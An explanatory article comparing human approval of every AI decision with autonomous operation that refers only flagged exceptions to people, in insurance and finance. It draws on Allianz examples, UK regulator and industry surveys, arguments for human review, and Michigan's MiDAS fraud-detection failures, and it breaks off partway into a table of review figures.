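# Human review of every AI decision versus autonomous operation with human intervention on exceptions

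## What per-decision review and exception-based operation are

Per-decision review and exception-based operation are two ways of dividing work between people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a firm makes decisions about customers, such as whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, uphold a complaint or give a refund. Under per-decision review, a person approves or makes every decision before it takes effect. Under exception-based operation, AI decisions take effect by default, and a person handles only the cases sent to them by a trigger, which is a rule, score, threshold or customer request. Some firms use both for claims that look similar from the outside.

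Both practices are older than current AI systems. For decades, lenders have used automatic credit scores to accept or decline clear-cut loan applications and referred the rest to an underwriter, an employee who judges whether a risk is worth taking. Insurers refer unusual applications in much the same way. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), points out that many of these earlier systems did narrow, well-defined tasks and behaved predictably once in use. Newer systems can work through a letter of complaint or a pile of invoices, and some are AI agents, which carry out several steps and use software tools to act rather than only answer. So the question of which cases to refer to a person now arises for many decisions that once required a person just to read the file.

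### One claim under both arrangements

The German insurer Allianz uses per-decision review for a small, common kind of claim in Australia, and its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives an invented example. A storm cuts the power to Laura's home in Adelaide for 20 hours, and she files an online claim for 250 Australian dollars' worth of spoiled food. Seven AI agents handle the claim. A planner agent starts the process while a cyber agent looks after data security. A coverage agent checks that her policy pays for spoiled food, a weather agent confirms that a storm matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. Finally, an audit agent writes a summary of what the others decided and sends it to an employee, who makes the payment decision. Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says, "By design, payout decisions are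 never automated." The employee receives the case less than five minutes after Laura files.

If the employee has gone home, the claim waits, and Laura gets neither her money nor a refusal. According to Allianz, the whole process now takes a day or a few hours instead of several days. The agents need only minutes, so much of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for a person and on the payment itself. What the employee sees also matters, because she starts from a summary that another part of the same system wrote.

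Allianz uses exception-based operation for pet insurance claims in Germany. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes the general method. The customer uploads an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. Uncertain cases go to a human expert. In 2025 the company processed 49.7% of its German pet claims with no person involved, and it paid simple ones within a few hours.

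Under exception-based operation, the same agents run the same checks on Laura's claim, but the system then compares the result with a list of triggers. If the claim meets none of them, the system pays the 250 dollars without any employee seeing the case. If the weather record does not match, or the fraud agent has found something, the claim joins a queue and a person decides it, just as under per-decision review. When the employee is absent, flagged claims therefore wait for her return, while unflagged claims still go through.

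It is hard to tell from a firm's own description which arrangement it runs. In the pet insurance article, Allianz also mentions its Australian food claims and says that, as a safeguard, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. This could mean that a person approves every payment, as the company says elsewhere, but it could equally mean that payments go out automatically and only potential rejections go to a person.

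### Gates and switches

Per-decision review is usually called "human-in-the-loop" and exception-based operation "human-on-the-loop", but the spatial metaphor does not help much in telling them apart. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can step in from outside to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux call the first position a gate and the second a switch.

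Arrangements that look nearly identical on paper can differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Baum and Laux draw on an influential scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Although the levels are adjacent, the human's role changes from authorising the action to being able to stop it. An insurer could move from "pay on Friday if a handler approves" to "pay on Friday unless a handler objects" with the same staff and screens. The difference would show only when handlers fell behind, because claims they hadn't reviewed would be paid instead of held.

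Human oversight also varies in timing. Someone on the loop may watch decisions as they happen and stop one before it takes effect, review the logs every week and adjust the system for the future, or set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves. Baum and Laux class all three as human-on-the-loop, but only a person who can intervene before a decision takes effect can change that particular decision. When an insurer pays Laura's unflagged claim within seconds, people have chosen the triggers beforehand and may review a batch of such payments afterwards, but nobody is monitoring her claim as it goes through. Exception-based operation is a form of human-on-the-loop, but a limited one for most of the cases it handles.

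Flagged cases, however, cannot proceed without the person's approval. The classification therefore depends on which process is being considered. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route.

A gate need not provide any oversight. Baum and Laux hold that a compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become, because no decision can be issued without it. But they reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, in a way that substantially reduces the risks the AI creates. An employee who clicks "approve" on every claim without judging any of them does not meet that description. She affects when a decision takes effect but not what it is, because she would approve a wrong refusal as readily as a right one. Baum and Laux conclude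 that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than a perfunctory one in the loop.

Baum and Laux also define oversight as an on-the-loop role, so an overseer, as overseer, is never a necessary link in the chain. But a claims handler who reads the file, sees that the weather agent has looked up the wrong town and refuses to sign is surely overseeing the system in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the process needs her approval to continue. Baum and Laux can reply that she holds both roles at once, which they allow, though they warn that a person who helps to run a process is badly placed to judge it. The disagreement is then mostly about words, and on either view a person's presence in the chain does not determine whether anyone is overseeing the system.

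In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider human oversight effective to the degree that it makes harm less likely or less severe. One way it can do so is handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Another is error detection, where a person spots that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. Exception-based operation depends mainly on handover, while per-decision review depends almost entirely on error detection. Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight that creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

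### Five levels of autonomy

Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by what is left for the person to do, following *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A firm can therefore choose either per-decision review or exception-based operation, whatever system it has bought.

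| Level | The person's role in Mills | An example from Mills | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | An adviser has AI summarise notes on a customer | The person decides; there is no AI decision to review |
| 2. Collaborator | Works together with the AI | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case file | The same, though the line begins to blur |
| 3. Consultant | Decides after the AI recommends | AI compares products across the market; an adviser signs off | Per-decision review |
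| 4. Approver | Authorises what the AI has prepared | AI drafts a report of suspicious activity; an analyst approves the filing | Either, depending on how much needs approval |
| 5. Observer | Monitors while the AI acts within set limits | AI resolves service requests from end to end; people review quality and complaints | Exception-based operation, if triggers exist |

The last column is not from Mills, and the fourth row, the approver level, is ambiguous. Mills's summary of this level says that the AI prepares and the human authorises, which is per-decision review. Elsewhere, he describes approvers as dealing with "higher-risk steps or exceptions", which is exception-based operation. Other restatements of the original scale are also closer to exception-based operation. In the *TrustX* framework, the agent seeks approval only in specified risk scenarios, and in *Defining AI Agents* (2026),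 it turns to the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. Describing a bank's staff as approvers therefore does not establish whether a person sees each loan.

Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a lender already assesses applications automatically and replaces its old scoring model with an AI model, but keeps the same referral rules, the people in the process do the same work as before. The level of autonomy hardly changes, even if the new model is much better or much worse than the old one.

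The phrase "human-in-the-loop" is no more reliable as a guide. The glossary in Mills defines it as requiring a person to review or approve the output before anyone acts on it. Allianz uses it the same way for the Australian food claims and for Insurance Copilot, a claims tool whose output, Allianz explains, the handler verifies before making the final call. But Allianz's AI principles use the phrase to mean that designated people monitor a system and can intervene. Those principles cover the pet claims, about half of which no person touches. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) defines the term in almost the opposite way from Mills: the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where the human keeps the final say. These differences need not be attempts to mislead, but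 the phrase alone is no evidence that a person looked at a given decision.

### Triggers, sample audits and appeals

Exception-based operation depends almost entirely on its triggers, the conditions for calling a person. Cheng and Cheng list large financial impact, low confidence, unfamiliar cases and compliance rules as typical triggers. In the design they propose, an agent that meets a trigger sends a structured request containing the state of the task, the agent's proposed action and confidence level, and any constraints. A separate component finds the employee with the right role, delivers the request and returns the answer to the agent, which then carries on.

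A confidence trigger sends a case to a person when the system's confidence score falls below a threshold. This kind of trigger makes the most efficient use of reviewers' time because it sends them the doubtful cases, but it works only to the extent that low scores coincide with errors. If the software misreads a date and gives the reading a high score, the claim goes through without review. A value limit sends every claim above a certain sum to a person, whatever its confidence score. However, it can miss a small error repeated across thousands of small claims, because none of them reaches the limit.

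Firms may also refer cases to a person when the customer is vulnerable, meaning that illness, bereavement or money trouble makes them more likely to come to harm. The firm has to know about the vulnerability, or the system has to infer it from what the customer writes, and people in difficulty do not always mention it. Another common trigger is an adverse decision, such as a refused loan or a denied claim. If the system may approve claims but not refuse them, a person reviews every wrongful refusal it proposes. This rule does not send wrongful payments for review, and it sends underpayments only if the firm counts partial payment as adverse.

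Finally, the customer can ask for a person. Allianz promises its customers access to a human contact at all times, so that nobody gets trapped in an "AI loop". This trigger doesn't require sophisticated software, but it helps only customers who know they can ask and have some reason to think they should.

A firm can use several triggers together, and choosing the mix is most of the design work. Mills expects retail finance to automate routine and easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter a lot to the customer.

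Triggers are easy to confuse with sample audits, in which people check randomly chosen decisions that met no trigger, usually after those decisions have taken effect. A trigger finds only the kinds of case that somebody thought to look for, whereas a random sample can turn up mistakes that nobody foresaw and lets the firm estimate how common they are. The audit usually does little for customers outside the sample until the firm acts on what it has found. If the firm holds back a batch of decisions until the check is complete, Baum and Laux would class the check as real-time supervision, however long it takes, because the person can still stop a decision before it takes effect.

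An appeal is a customer's challenge to a single decision after it has been made. It differs from a request for a person mainly in timing, since the request can stop an AI decision before it takes effect and an appeal has to undo it afterwards. Appeals also rarely catch errors in the customer's favour, because hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment.

### How each arrangement fails

Per-decision review fails when it becomes nominal review, often called rubber-stamping, in which the person approving a decision lacks the time, information or authority to change it. A related cause of failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which can affect even a reviewer with enough time and authority. Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss the system's mistakes. Data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions,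 which are those taken without meaningful human involvement, and a reviewer's signature alone may not exempt a decision from those rules.

Exception-based operation fails when a wrong decision meets no trigger and takes effect without human review. Even excellent reviewers can't catch these unflagged errors, because they never see the cases.

Two rates describe these failures. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that reviewers correct, out of those they see. The capture rate is the share of all wrong AI decisions that the triggers send to a person. Suppose an insurer's system gets 100 claims wrong in a month. Under per-decision review, reviewers see all 100, and if they correct 40, the catch rate is 40%. Under exception-based operation, if the triggers send 40 of the 100 to reviewers, the capture rate is 40% and the other 60 are unflagged errors. Reviewers can also miss mistakes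 in the 40 they see, so exception-based operation is exposed to both kinds of failure. It may still do better if reviewers who see fewer cases, and know that something about each one looked odd, catch a much larger share of the mistakes.

Neither rate appears in a firm's ordinary records. A count of overrides combines the mistakes reviewers corrected with the sound decisions they wrongly changed, and omits the mistakes they missed. A count of flagged cases measures the reviewers' workload. To learn either rate, the firm needs an independent way to establish which decisions were wrong, such as planting known errors among the cases or having experts decide a random sample again without seeing the system's answer.

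## What firms report about how they supervise AI decisions

In surveys about AI, most firms report that people still make or approve sensitive decisions and that AI acts alone mainly on routine work. But few surveys directly cover per-decision review or exception-based operation. Surveys also differ in whether they count firms, AI systems or individual managers' answers, so similar figures may measure quite different things.

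### UK financial firms in 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA survey AI in UK finance every few years and, unlike many organisations that publish such figures, have no AI product to sell. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the results of their fourth survey, released in October 2026. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers sent 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within 12 months, according to DIGIT's news report on the survey, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

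Firms could report more than one kind of agent. About 80% used agents for decision support, which suggests that nearly every firm with agents has at least one that only advises. Fewer firms, 46%, had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement.

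Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a briefing for lawyers, describes most of the AI agents it discusses as decision support, meaning that humans make and execute the decisions. If the decision concerns a customer, this is human review of every decision. Under conditional autonomy, the agent proceeds alone until it reaches an action that requires approval, which is closer to human intervention on exceptions.

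The 46% is harder to interpret because firms that use agents for different kinds of work could give the same answer. An agent that pays every spoiled-food claim under 300 dollars and refers the rest to a handler acts within predefined rules, and so does an agent that files incoming letters in the right folder, but only the claims agent decides anything about a customer.

The tasks firms give agents are therefore at least as informative as how much autonomy the agents have. Firms most often used them for office productivity and writing software. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of the 105 firms, or about nine, used them for any one sensitive activity, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. "Approving customer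 outcomes" is the closest published category to claims, loans and complaints.

The other 96 may still decide some loan applications without a person reading them, because the question was about agents, and much automatic decision-making in finance involves none. A lender that relies on an old scoring model could truthfully answer that no agent approves its customer outcomes. The low figure is good evidence that firms are reluctant to give this work to the newest systems, but weak evidence about how often a person sees a decision.

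### Why the 2024 figures are not a baseline

The regulators' previous survey covered all kinds of AI, including older scoring models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives results from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. Of the use cases, meaning separate applications of AI within a firm, 55% had some degree of automated decision-making. A further breakdown includes "semi-autonomous" systems, which make a range of decisions on their own but involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. This closely matches exception-based operation. Fully autonomous decision-making made up 2% of use cases, and automation with "dynamic models" another 2%.

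It is unclear what the report's 24% figure for semi-autonomous systems is a share of. The Bank of England writes that 55% of use cases involved automated decisions, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". Read literally, this means 24% of 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. However, the two 2% figures in the same passage are shares of all use cases, so the 24% may be too, in which case "of those" is a mistake. A third possibility is that the 24% is a share of firms, because the accompanying chart is labelled as a percentage of firms.

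Counted by use case, exception-based operation covered between 13% and 24% of AI applications in 2024, several times the share of full autonomy. Another 27% to 38% of use cases involved automated decision-making, but the report does not describe what kind. Some of these may have been systems whose proposals a person had to approve. If most were, human review of every decision would have been more common than exception-based operation among the firms surveyed.

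The 2% figure from 2024 is a share of use cases and the 2% figure from 2026 is a share of firms, so comparing them can't show whether full autonomy has become more common. Suppose 100 firms have 20 AI systems each. If two of the firms each run one fully autonomous system, the share of firms is 2% and the share of systems is 0.1%. If 2% of all the systems are fully autonomous, those 40 systems could belong to as few as two firms or as many as 40.

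Real firms also vary much more than those in the example. In 2024 the median firm had nine use cases, while the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all systems reported in that survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business. A count of systems therefore mostly reflects the practice of a few large institutions, whereas a count of firms gives a small lender the same weight as a big bank.

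The group of respondents and the questions also changed. The regulators caution against directly comparing even the simplest figure, the share of firms using AI, which rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026. Autonomy is harder to compare because the 2026 question about agents leaves out many of the conventional models that made up most of the 2024 count. In 2024, only 17% of use cases ran on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents.

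The Bank of England does not break down its automation figures by materiality, so they do not show how important the automated decisions are. The semi-autonomous systems could be deciding insurance claims or sorting internal IT requests. Firms rated 62% of their 2024 use cases as low in materiality and 16% as high, and the high ones were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. Those areas include many of the decisions that matter to customers.

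### Exceptions for routine work, approval for sensitive work

*Bounded Autonomy*, from the online business software marketplace G2, draws on 303 interviews with business professionals in technology, finance, healthcare, manufacturing and retail. In 54% of the interviews, people described exception-based review. In another 39%, they said a person reviews every output or every step of the work. The remaining 7% described checkpoints, where a person reviews only the higher-stakes decisions or approvals.

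In regulated or high-stakes settings, however, 77% of respondents would let AI assist only with a person's approval, 17% would allow it no autonomy, and only 4% would accept limited autonomy in narrowly defined cases.

A single firm can easily belong to both the 54% and the 77%. A retailer might let its system grant refunds for late parcels and call in a person only when the customer's account looks unusual, but require an employee to approve any settlement with a customer injured by a faulty product. It would report that it usually reviews only exceptions but requires human approval for sensitive work.

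The overlap must be large. If both percentages refer to the same 303 people, they add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents gave both answers. Adding the 17% who allow no autonomy brings the share with a strict rule for sensitive work to 94%, so at least 48% must combine such a rule with exception-based review elsewhere. Nearly all of the 54% who favoured exception-based operation were therefore describing a default for ordinary work only.

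The outcome therefore depends on what counts as "sensitive", and each respondent used their own definition. G2 lists claims handling and returns among the structured, repeatable processes in which trust in AI is highest. But for actions that face customers, business partners or other outsiders, it reports that 62% would let AI draft or support them only if a human finalises them, and 27% want people to handle them entirely. Paying a claim is both a structured process and a commitment to a customer, so two insurers with the same misgivings about AI could classify it differently and end up with opposite arrangements.

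Some of the firms that review every decision may be doing so only temporarily. G2 reports that 39% treat full human review as the condition for trusting a system, while 55% move to reviewing exceptions or samples once the system has proved reliable. A firm in its first month with a new claims system might therefore report reviewing every decision, then give a different answer a year later under the same policy. A single round of interviews cannot distinguish firms that intend to keep reviewing every decision from those that intend to stop once the system proves reliable.

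Firms that review by exception need a way to identify exceptions, and the interview results on this are less reassuring. Of the respondents, 49% relied mainly on manual checks with few automated guardrails, 38% had rules, thresholds or limits built into the work, and 13% had several layers of automated validation and testing. So at most 51% had much automation for identifying exceptions, while 54% said they reviewed by exception. These figures are close enough to be compatible, but some of the 54% may depend on an employee noticing that something looks wrong.

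#### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews let people describe what they do instead of choosing the closest option on a form, but someone then has to sort the descriptions into categories. G2 used AI to analyse the transcripts, with repeated validation, and its research team reviewed each transcript. The interviews lasted between four and 32 minutes, and the shortest can hardly have covered a firm's review arrangements in much depth. G2 selected participants for their direct experience with AI, so the sample leaves out firms that have avoided it.

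G2's detailed breakdowns do not match its headline figures. The headline figure for reviewing every output or step is 39%, but a breakdown of the same subject gives 36% for reviewing every output, and a later passage on reliability gives 43% for reviewing every output or step. Checkpoints are the main method for 7%, but 27% require a checkpoint or final approval. Overlapping answers or percentages taken from different subsets of the interviews could explain some of these differences, but G2 does not give the number of people behind each figure.

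G2 reports the same figure, 42%, with two contradictory meanings. In its advice to software companies, it writes that only 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. In its findings, 42% is the share who think autonomous agents are still several years away from core workflows. The first version is probably a mistake, because the second appears repeatedly and fits the surrounding figures, such as the 35% who expect viable adoption within 12 months only in limited workflows. The 42% figure is therefore probably not evidence of how many firms currently let agents run unsupervised.

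G2 also has a commercial interest in the subject. It addresses the study to software vendors and advises them to package their products around exception-based oversight, with adjustable thresholds and escalation. This is a reason to treat exact differences, such as the one between 54% and 39%, as rough indications. It does not make the 54% wrong, and the same study contains plenty of evidence of caution.

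### What counts as autonomy

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for cybersecurity education, surveyed 340 IT and security professionals around the world between 15 January and 1 March 2026. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those had given the agents "some level of autonomy". Its sister publication CIO Dive left out "some level of" when it repeated the finding, and reported that 93% of the firms with agents were giving them autonomy.

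Cognetryx, a technology vendor, reports on its blog that 7% of firms with AI agents keep a human in every decision. The other 93% allow some autonomy. This group includes the 55% of firms that allow limited autonomy with active human oversight, the 33% that allow conditional autonomy, in which the agent acts on its own within set guardrails, and the 5% that allow high autonomy.

The survey counts firms where a person approves each decision separately from the 55% with active oversight, which Cognetryx calls "the familiar human-in-the-loop model". Active oversight might mean that an employee approves nearly every action, or that she watches a dashboard and can step in. The share of firms with agents that have something like per-decision review could therefore be as low as 7% or as high as 62%. The survey is clearer about how many firms allow conditional or high autonomy, which is 38% of those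 with agents and about 24% of all firms surveyed.

Customer service was the most common use of agents, at 63%, while the UK figure for automated customer communications was only 16%. Geography alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Customer service is the broader category and presumably includes many more systems, such as agents that find policy documents for call-centre employees but send nothing to customers.

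According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), Anjuna commissioned the survey. Anjuna sells tools to govern autonomous software as it runs, as well as confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it, so it has an interest in a report that banks have adopted agents faster than they have secured them. The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Security staff are well placed to know which agents a bank has installed and what those agents can reach, but they may have little idea whether a loan officer reads an application before confirming the agent's recommendation.

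Adoption figures often appear in discussions of how firms supervise AI, although they don't measure supervision. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), produced with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and other public bodies, found that 81% of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting AI at some level. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) puts the share experimenting with agentic AI at 52%. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses what appears to be the same survey and reports that about 21% of firms had moved beyond the pilot stage. It suggests that these are mostly young technology firms using products with regulatory rules and risk limits built in.

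A firm experimenting with agents may supervise them in any way, including by having a person approve every step. The gap between 52% and 21% is still a useful warning, because most of the firms experimenting with agents had not put them into regular use. A firm testing agents with ten employees and a firm whose agents serve a million customers may both answer yes to a survey question about whether they "have" agents.

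Deloitte, which sells advice on governing AI agents, reports that 71% of financial companies plan to deploy agentic AI within two years and that 23% have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Firms judge for themselves whether their model is mature, and a firm where a person approves every payment might call its governance immature because it has not yet written a policy for agents.

### The surveys compared

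| Survey | Who answered | Unit counted | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, 2026, as reported by DIGIT | 105 UK financial firms | Firms | Agents with "broad autonomy" | 2% |
| The same survey | The same 105 firms | Firms, including those with plans | Agents for sensitive activities, such as approving customer outcomes | No more than 9% |
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | Use cases, though a chart label refers to firms | "Semi-autonomous", with people involved in critical or ambiguous decisions | 24%, possibly of the 55% with automated decisions |
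| G2 | 303 business professionals in several industries | Interviews | Exception-based human review | 54% |
| The same study | The same interviews | Interviews | AI only assists in sensitive work, with human approval | 77% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive | 340 IT and security professionals | Financial firms with agents | "Some level of autonomy" | 93% |
| Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026 | Financial firms worldwide | Firms | Experimenting with agentic AI | 52% |

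The figures range from 2% to 93% mainly because the surveys worded their questions differently. Few firms say they give AI something close to full independence: 2% in the UK survey and 5% of firms with agents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey. Nearly all report some independence when the question counts any degree of it. The surveys agree fairly well that many firms let AI act on its own, but rarely without limits.

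### Decisions that the surveys do not count

None of these results gives the share of customer decisions that take effect without human involvement. An insurer might have 12 AI systems, 11 of which help employees write letters and summarise files, while the twelfth pays small claims automatically and handles 90% of the insurer's decisions. A survey of firms would record that this insurer uses AI both to support decisions and to execute actions within rules. A survey of use cases would record one semi-autonomous system in 12. Neither would show that the insurer's customers mostly experience exception-based operation.

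Allianz's figure for German pet insurance is more informative, even though it covers one product at one company, because it counts the claims that no person handled. An industry survey could ask for the same number, separately for approvals and rejections, since a firm may automate nearly all approvals and no rejections. Firms should be able to answer from their own records, which usually show when a case went to an employee.

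Records of that kind would also reduce reliance on what respondents choose to report. A bank answering its own regulator's survey has some reason to understate how freely its systems act, even when the regulator publishes only anonymous totals. A manager responding to a software marketplace may prefer to sound advanced. The size of either effect is hard to know, but they work in opposite directions, which is another reason not to treat the gap between the UK and industry figures as a real difference in practice.

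The term "human approval" is no more precise than "autonomy". Lewis Silkin lists it with pre-deployment review and vendor checks as controls that UK firms widely reported, and finds that controls are stronger before a system goes live than afterwards. Here the term may well mean that a committee approved the system for launch, not that anyone approves its individual decisions. Even where an employee approves each decision, the surveys record only that the step exists, not whether the employee catches mistakes.

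In exception-based operation, no employee sees the unflagged cases, so figures on checks after launch are more revealing than figures on policies. While 94% of the UK firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and about the same share did periodic reviews. The published figures don't show whether the firms that let AI act are the ones that monitor it. If they are not, some firms can't know how many unflagged errors they make.

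Dependence on outside suppliers adds to the problem. Third-party systems made up 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rated highly material. For these, Legal 500 reports, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. An employee who reviews every claim can compare the result with the customer's documents, even if she knows little about the model. A firm that reviews only low-confidence cases has to trust the confidence score, and if the score comes from a vendor's model, the firm may not know what a low score means.

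## The case for a person approving every consequential decision

Medical associations, lawyers for benefit claimants and some legislators argue that an AI decision with serious consequences for someone should not take effect until a person has examined the case. Many firms take a similar approach, including the 77% in G2's interviews that would let AI only assist with sensitive work. But a firm may just want to avoid expensive mistakes, while the advocates' main argument is that the firm has a duty to the person affected.

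The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, calls on health insurers to have a person examine the patient's records before they refuse care (*AMA adopts policy calling for more oversight of AI in prior authorization*). The reviewers should have expertise in the treatment concerned and no incentive to deny it. Bruce Scott, as the AMA's president, said more broadly that decisions about care belong to doctors and patients, and that AI should not intrude on them when nobody regulates or supervises it (Medical Economics, 2025). In *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the Texas Medical Association describes its successful support for a 2025 state law by Senator Charles Schwertner, a doctor, that allows only qualified people to make such denials.

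These demands are narrower than review of every decision. The AMA wants a person to examine refusals, but Healio (2023) reports that the AMA also supports automation that speeds up prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of a treatment in advance. An insurer could satisfy the AMA by letting software approve treatments on its own and sending every proposed refusal to a doctor, but that would be exception-based operation.

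### Four arguments

The most familiar argument is that a reviewer can stop a mistake before it does harm. If an insurer wrongly denies a claim, an appeal may recover the money but not the months the patient spent without treatment. This argument depends on the reviewers' accuracy, because any mistake they miss still reaches the customer after a delay. It is stronger for surgery than for spoiled food, because a later correction would undo less of the harm.

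A reviewer may know, or be able to find out, something that the system was never given. For example, she can call the customer and learn that he missed a deadline because he was in hospital. She doesn't need to be better than the software at reading the file, but she must judge the new facts correctly and have the time and permission to look for them.

Per-decision review also gives the customer an identifiable person who answers for the result. That person can explain her reasons, and a manager or a court can question her about them, which is most useful when she was wrong. But if she could not have decided otherwise, she merely takes the blame. A firm could instead make one executive answerable for everything its system does, but the executive could rarely explain why the system refused a particular loan.

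The remaining argument is that anyone subject to a serious decision is owed judgment by another person, even if AI makes fewer mistakes than any reviewer. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the case for humans as error-catchers to weaken as machines improve. They instead defend human judgment on grounds of equality, arguing that whoever judges should also be able to face judgment. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers several justifications for a general right to human judgment, finds none sufficient, and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

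The appeal to equality is most persuasive when the decision accuses someone. A claims handler who refuses a claim for spoiled food as fraudulent is judging the customer, while one who pays it is hardly doing so. The argument requires reviewers to be attentive, though not necessarily accurate, because an employee who approves a refusal without considering it has not judged anyone.

### How Michigan's MiDAS system found fraud

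Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, law professor Michele Gilman called the system "a case study in all the ways an algorithm can go wrong." MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules and was much simpler than current AI, but lawsuits and audits have revealed far more about how it worked than is usually known about a private insurer's system.

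To save money, the agency planned to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's ruling in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) records that a contractor also recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff saw such a determination as too punitive. Defenders of human review consider the staff's reluctance one of the reasons to have a person involved.

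MiDAS first compared benefit payments with the quarterly wages that employers reported. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and properly claims benefits for the other eight. The formula assigns her 500 dollars in wages for every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

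MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. They had 10 days to respond if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. The emails told them only to check their online accounts, without mentioning fraud. Because the system reviewed the previous six years, many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer had any reason to check.

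If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS found the claimant guilty of intentional fraud. It did the same if she explained her claim by choosing "I needed the money" or either of two answers saying that somebody else had filed or reported for her, even if she denied any intent. Michigan law defined fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, but the software could not establish what anyone intended.

MiDAS next issued one notice about the overpayment, another about the fraud, and a list of the sums due. The fraud notice did not include the agency's reasons for thinking the claimant had acted deliberately. Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system could send someone five or six notices about eligibility and then a fraud notice for each. The penalty was four times the overpayment for overpayments of $500 or more and twice the overpayment for smaller ones, with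 interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### What the state's reviews found

Press reports on Michigan's unemployment fraud cases often give error rates of 93% for decisions made by computer alone and 44% for those with some human involvement. The Associated Press (2017) reported both figures in May 2017, when the state was partway through its reviews. The 93% covers only a first batch of cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts behind it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), released the same day as the Associated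 Press report, gives 47.5% rather than 44% for cases with staff involvement. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

| Announcement | Cases | Reviewed | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, first batch | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
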